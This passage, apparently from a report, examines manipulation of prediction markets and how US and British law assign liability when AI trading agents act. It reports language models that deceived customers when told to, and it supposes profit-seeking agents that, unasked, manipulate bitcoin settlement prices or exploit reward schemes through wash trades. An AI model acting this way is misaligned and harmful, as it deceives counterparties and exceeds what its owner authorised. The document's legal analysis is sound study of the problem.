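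A merchant could try to lie just enough to stay under the threshold. Yang and colleagues calculate that a perfect strategist would mislead only 2.3% of customers this way, or 12.5% if mistaken complaints were four times as common. Language models told to try this misjudged the threshold and lied far too much. They lost their reputations but still misled 24–35% of customers.

In a prediction market, unlike a shop, the outcome eventually shows whether some of an agent's statements were true. But complaints would be much less reliable than in a shop. Shoppers' mistaken complaints are random, whereas a trader who has just lost money to an agent has a motive to accuse it, and a rival could send 100 agents to do so. An order book also matches traders by price, so a bad reputation wouldn't reduce an agent's business. The exchange would have to penalize the agent in some other way, such as by lowering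 its position limit or requiring a larger deposit. Those penalties fail if the owner can simply open a new account, so they need identity checks too.

### What US law asks of exchanges

Core Principle 3 allows US exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and it covers event contracts as well as wheat futures. The exchange usually certifies that a contract meets this requirement. Bloomberg Government's *CFTC Offers First Guidance on Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that established exchanges had complained about prediction markets using self-certification to open markets without explicit approval. In the March advisory, CFTC staff asked exchanges to consult them before listing contracts that might be vulnerable to manipulation.

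A separate rule covers contracts on terrorism, assassination, war, gaming and illegal activity. The CFTC used to ban all five, at least formally. In June 2026, the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) proposed judging each contract individually, on factors that include threats to market integrity and the exchange's ability to run the contract properly. Cahill's *CFTC Event Contract Proposal Outlines the Way Ahead for Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that the proposal favoured sports contracts on combined results, such as a final score or a season's statistics, over those that depend on one person's actions or on pure chance.

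The commission approved the final rule on 4 December 2026, and it takes effect 60 days after official publication. According to Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, the rule keeps the two steps, in which the CFTC asks whether a contract involves one of the five activities and, if so, whether the contract is against the public interest. A contract involves an activity only if something that happens in that activity determines the contract's payout.

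The five categories cover neither the temperature in Paris nor the price of bitcoin. If a US exchange listed the contracts that people appear to have manipulated on Polymarket, the main protection would be Core Principle 3, which depends heavily on the exchange's own judgement. Exchanges earn fees from popular contracts, including badly designed ones. Polymarket's international site, where the bitcoin trades took place, is outside this system.

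Chmiel (2026), in *CFTC Puts Prediction-Market Rewards Under the Microscope*, reports that CFTC staff also warned in an August advisory about wash trading and guaranteed profits from the rewards that exchanges pay to attract trading. Suppose a measles contract trades at 31 cents, and the two sides pay fees of about 1.5 and 0.4 cents. If the exchange pays each side a reward of one cent per contract, two accounts with the same owner can trade with each other and make 0.1 cents per contract without risk. A program could make $100 by trading 100,000 contracts this way, and an agent told to maximise profit might well find the trick by itself. Larsen, Molesworth and colleagues (2026), in *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets*, read the advisory as a sign that staff will examine reward schemes more closely, though it created no new obligations.

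### How manipulation law depends on intent

In February 2026, the CFTC's enforcement staff reminded traders that the ordinary rules for derivatives apply to prediction markets. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* lists the violations they mentioned: misuse of confidential information, wash sales and other prearranged trades, disruptive trading, fraud and manipulation. The staff were responding to cases in which Kalshi had accused insiders of misusing non-public information. Mondaq's *CFTC Issues Parallel Actions on Prediction Markets* notes that the alleged violations fell under section 6(c)(1) of the Commodity Exchange Act and the CFTC's Rule 180.1.

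Those provisions prohibit fraud and deceptive schemes, whether intentional or reckless. Heating a thermometer to win a bet on a US exchange would probably violate them, because the false reading deceives everyone on the other side of the bet. A different provision prohibits price manipulation itself. To prove it, the CFTC generally has to show that a trader could influence the price, that the price was artificial, that the trader caused the artificial price, and that she specifically intended to cause it. The ban on spoofing also depends on intent, since traders often cancel honest orders.

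A sincere belief can therefore be a defence. In 2018 the CFTC lost a case against the trading firm DRW, which had repeatedly bid for an interest-rate contract during the minutes that determined its settlement price. The bids raised that price and made the firm money. But DRW thought the contract was worth more than its market price and was willing to buy at the prices it bid. The judge found no proof that it intended to create an artificial price.

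Someone who buys bitcoin for ten seconds to win a bet, then sells it, would struggle to make the same argument. The CFTC would still have to identify her and show why she bought. Each purchase looks like any other, so the evidence would have to come from messages, the matching bets or the design of her software.

Software can provide very good evidence of a trader's intent. Michael Coscia, the first person convicted of spoofing in the United States, used programs that placed large orders and cancelled them within a fraction of a second. He made about $1.4 million in ten weeks in 2011. The jury was concerned with Coscia's intent rather than the program's, and the program's specification revealed it. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for large orders that would work as decoys and avoid being filled.

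### When the owner asked only for profit

An AI agent may have no such specification. Suppose an owner gives an agent accounts on a prediction market and a bitcoin exchange and tells it to make as much money as it can. After a few weeks of trial and error, it starts buying bitcoin just before its "up" contracts settle. The owner never asked for this and hasn't noticed.

No US court appears to have decided who is liable when an AI agent manipulates a price and its owner intended only to make money. The agent can't be, because it isn't a legal person. The agent might have written in its log that it bought to push up the closing price, but the CFTC would have to prove what the owner intended. When the owner starts the agent, he intends only to make money, which is legal. If he later reads the log and leaves the agent running, the case against him becomes much stronger, because he has chosen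 to let it continue.

Rule 180.1 is hard to apply to an owner who never checks what the agent does. Recklessness can be enough for liability, but it means something close to ignoring an obvious danger, not ordinary carelessness. In simulations, profit-seeking programs have discovered manipulation unprompted, which makes it harder to call the danger unforeseeable. A court may still not be persuaded that a hobbyist with a $500 account should have known about it.

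US derivatives law also treats what an agent does within the scope of its job as the act of whoever it works for. Congress wrote this rule with employees and brokers in mind. If an employee manipulates a price, the law can attribute her intent to her employer. A court could extend the rule to software, but the court would still need to find the required intent somewhere, and a program may have none that the law recognises.

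A developer that supplies a general language model to millions of people seems unlikely to be convicted for what one customer's agent does, since US prosecutors failed to convict even a programmer who built a tool for one trader. Jitesh Thakkar wrote software for Navinder Sarao, a British trader who admitted spoofing, and prosecutors charged Thakkar with helping him. The judge threw out the conspiracy charge, the jury couldn't agree on the others, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2019.

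A law that requires proof of intent gives owners some reason not to find out what their agents are doing. Exchanges can avoid this by making account holders responsible for every order, whatever they knew. CME's rulebook allows it to hold its members strictly liable for the acts of their agents. A prediction market could cancel an agent's profits from cheating even if its owner didn't know about it, and leave fines and prosecution for owners who did.

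Regulators could also require precautions. In 2015 the CFTC proposed that some automated traders register, test their systems and keep their source code available for inspection. Trading firms objected to handing over their code, and in 2020 the CFTC withdrew the plan and instead told exchanges to write their own rules against disruptions caused by electronic trading. Those rules are aimed mainly at malfunctions, but an agent can manipulate prices profitably without malfunctioning. Source code would also reveal little about a language-model agent, so a modern version of the 2015 proposal would need to require records of the agent's instructions, reasoning and trades.

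### How Britain handles the same conduct

British financial law puts less weight on intent. Its civil ban on market manipulation covers orders that give misleading signals or hold a price at an artificial level, unless the trader can show a legitimate reason and an accepted market practice. The regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to mislead. Investment firms that use trading algorithms must also have controls to prevent the algorithms from being used for market abuse. A firm whose AI agent learned to spoof would risk penalties under both rules, even if the firm had only told the agent to make a profit.

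But these rules apply to financial instruments, and Britain treats most bets on elections and sport as gambling. Under the Gambling Act 2005, cheating includes interfering with the event people are betting on or with the process of betting. The Gambling Commission has also used this law against suspected insiders, charging 15 people in April 2025 over bets on the date of the 2024 general election.

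Under British gambling law, a person can cheat without believing that he is cheating. The poker player Phil Ivey won £7.7 million at a London casino by persuading the dealer to turn certain cards around so that he could recognise them by tiny differences on their backs. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that this was cheating because he had deliberately arranged the cards, even though he sincerely believed it was legitimate. An owner whose agent interfered with an event without his knowledge would not have arranged anything, so gambling law might leave the same gap as US law.

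The Gambling Commission can void a substantially unfair bet without a conviction, usually within six months of the result, and the people who staked money on it then get it back. Applying this power to the Paris contracts would have removed the profit without anyone having to establish who heated the thermometer or whether a program placed the bet. Traders who had correctly bet on 18°C would have recovered their stakes but not the winnings they deserved.
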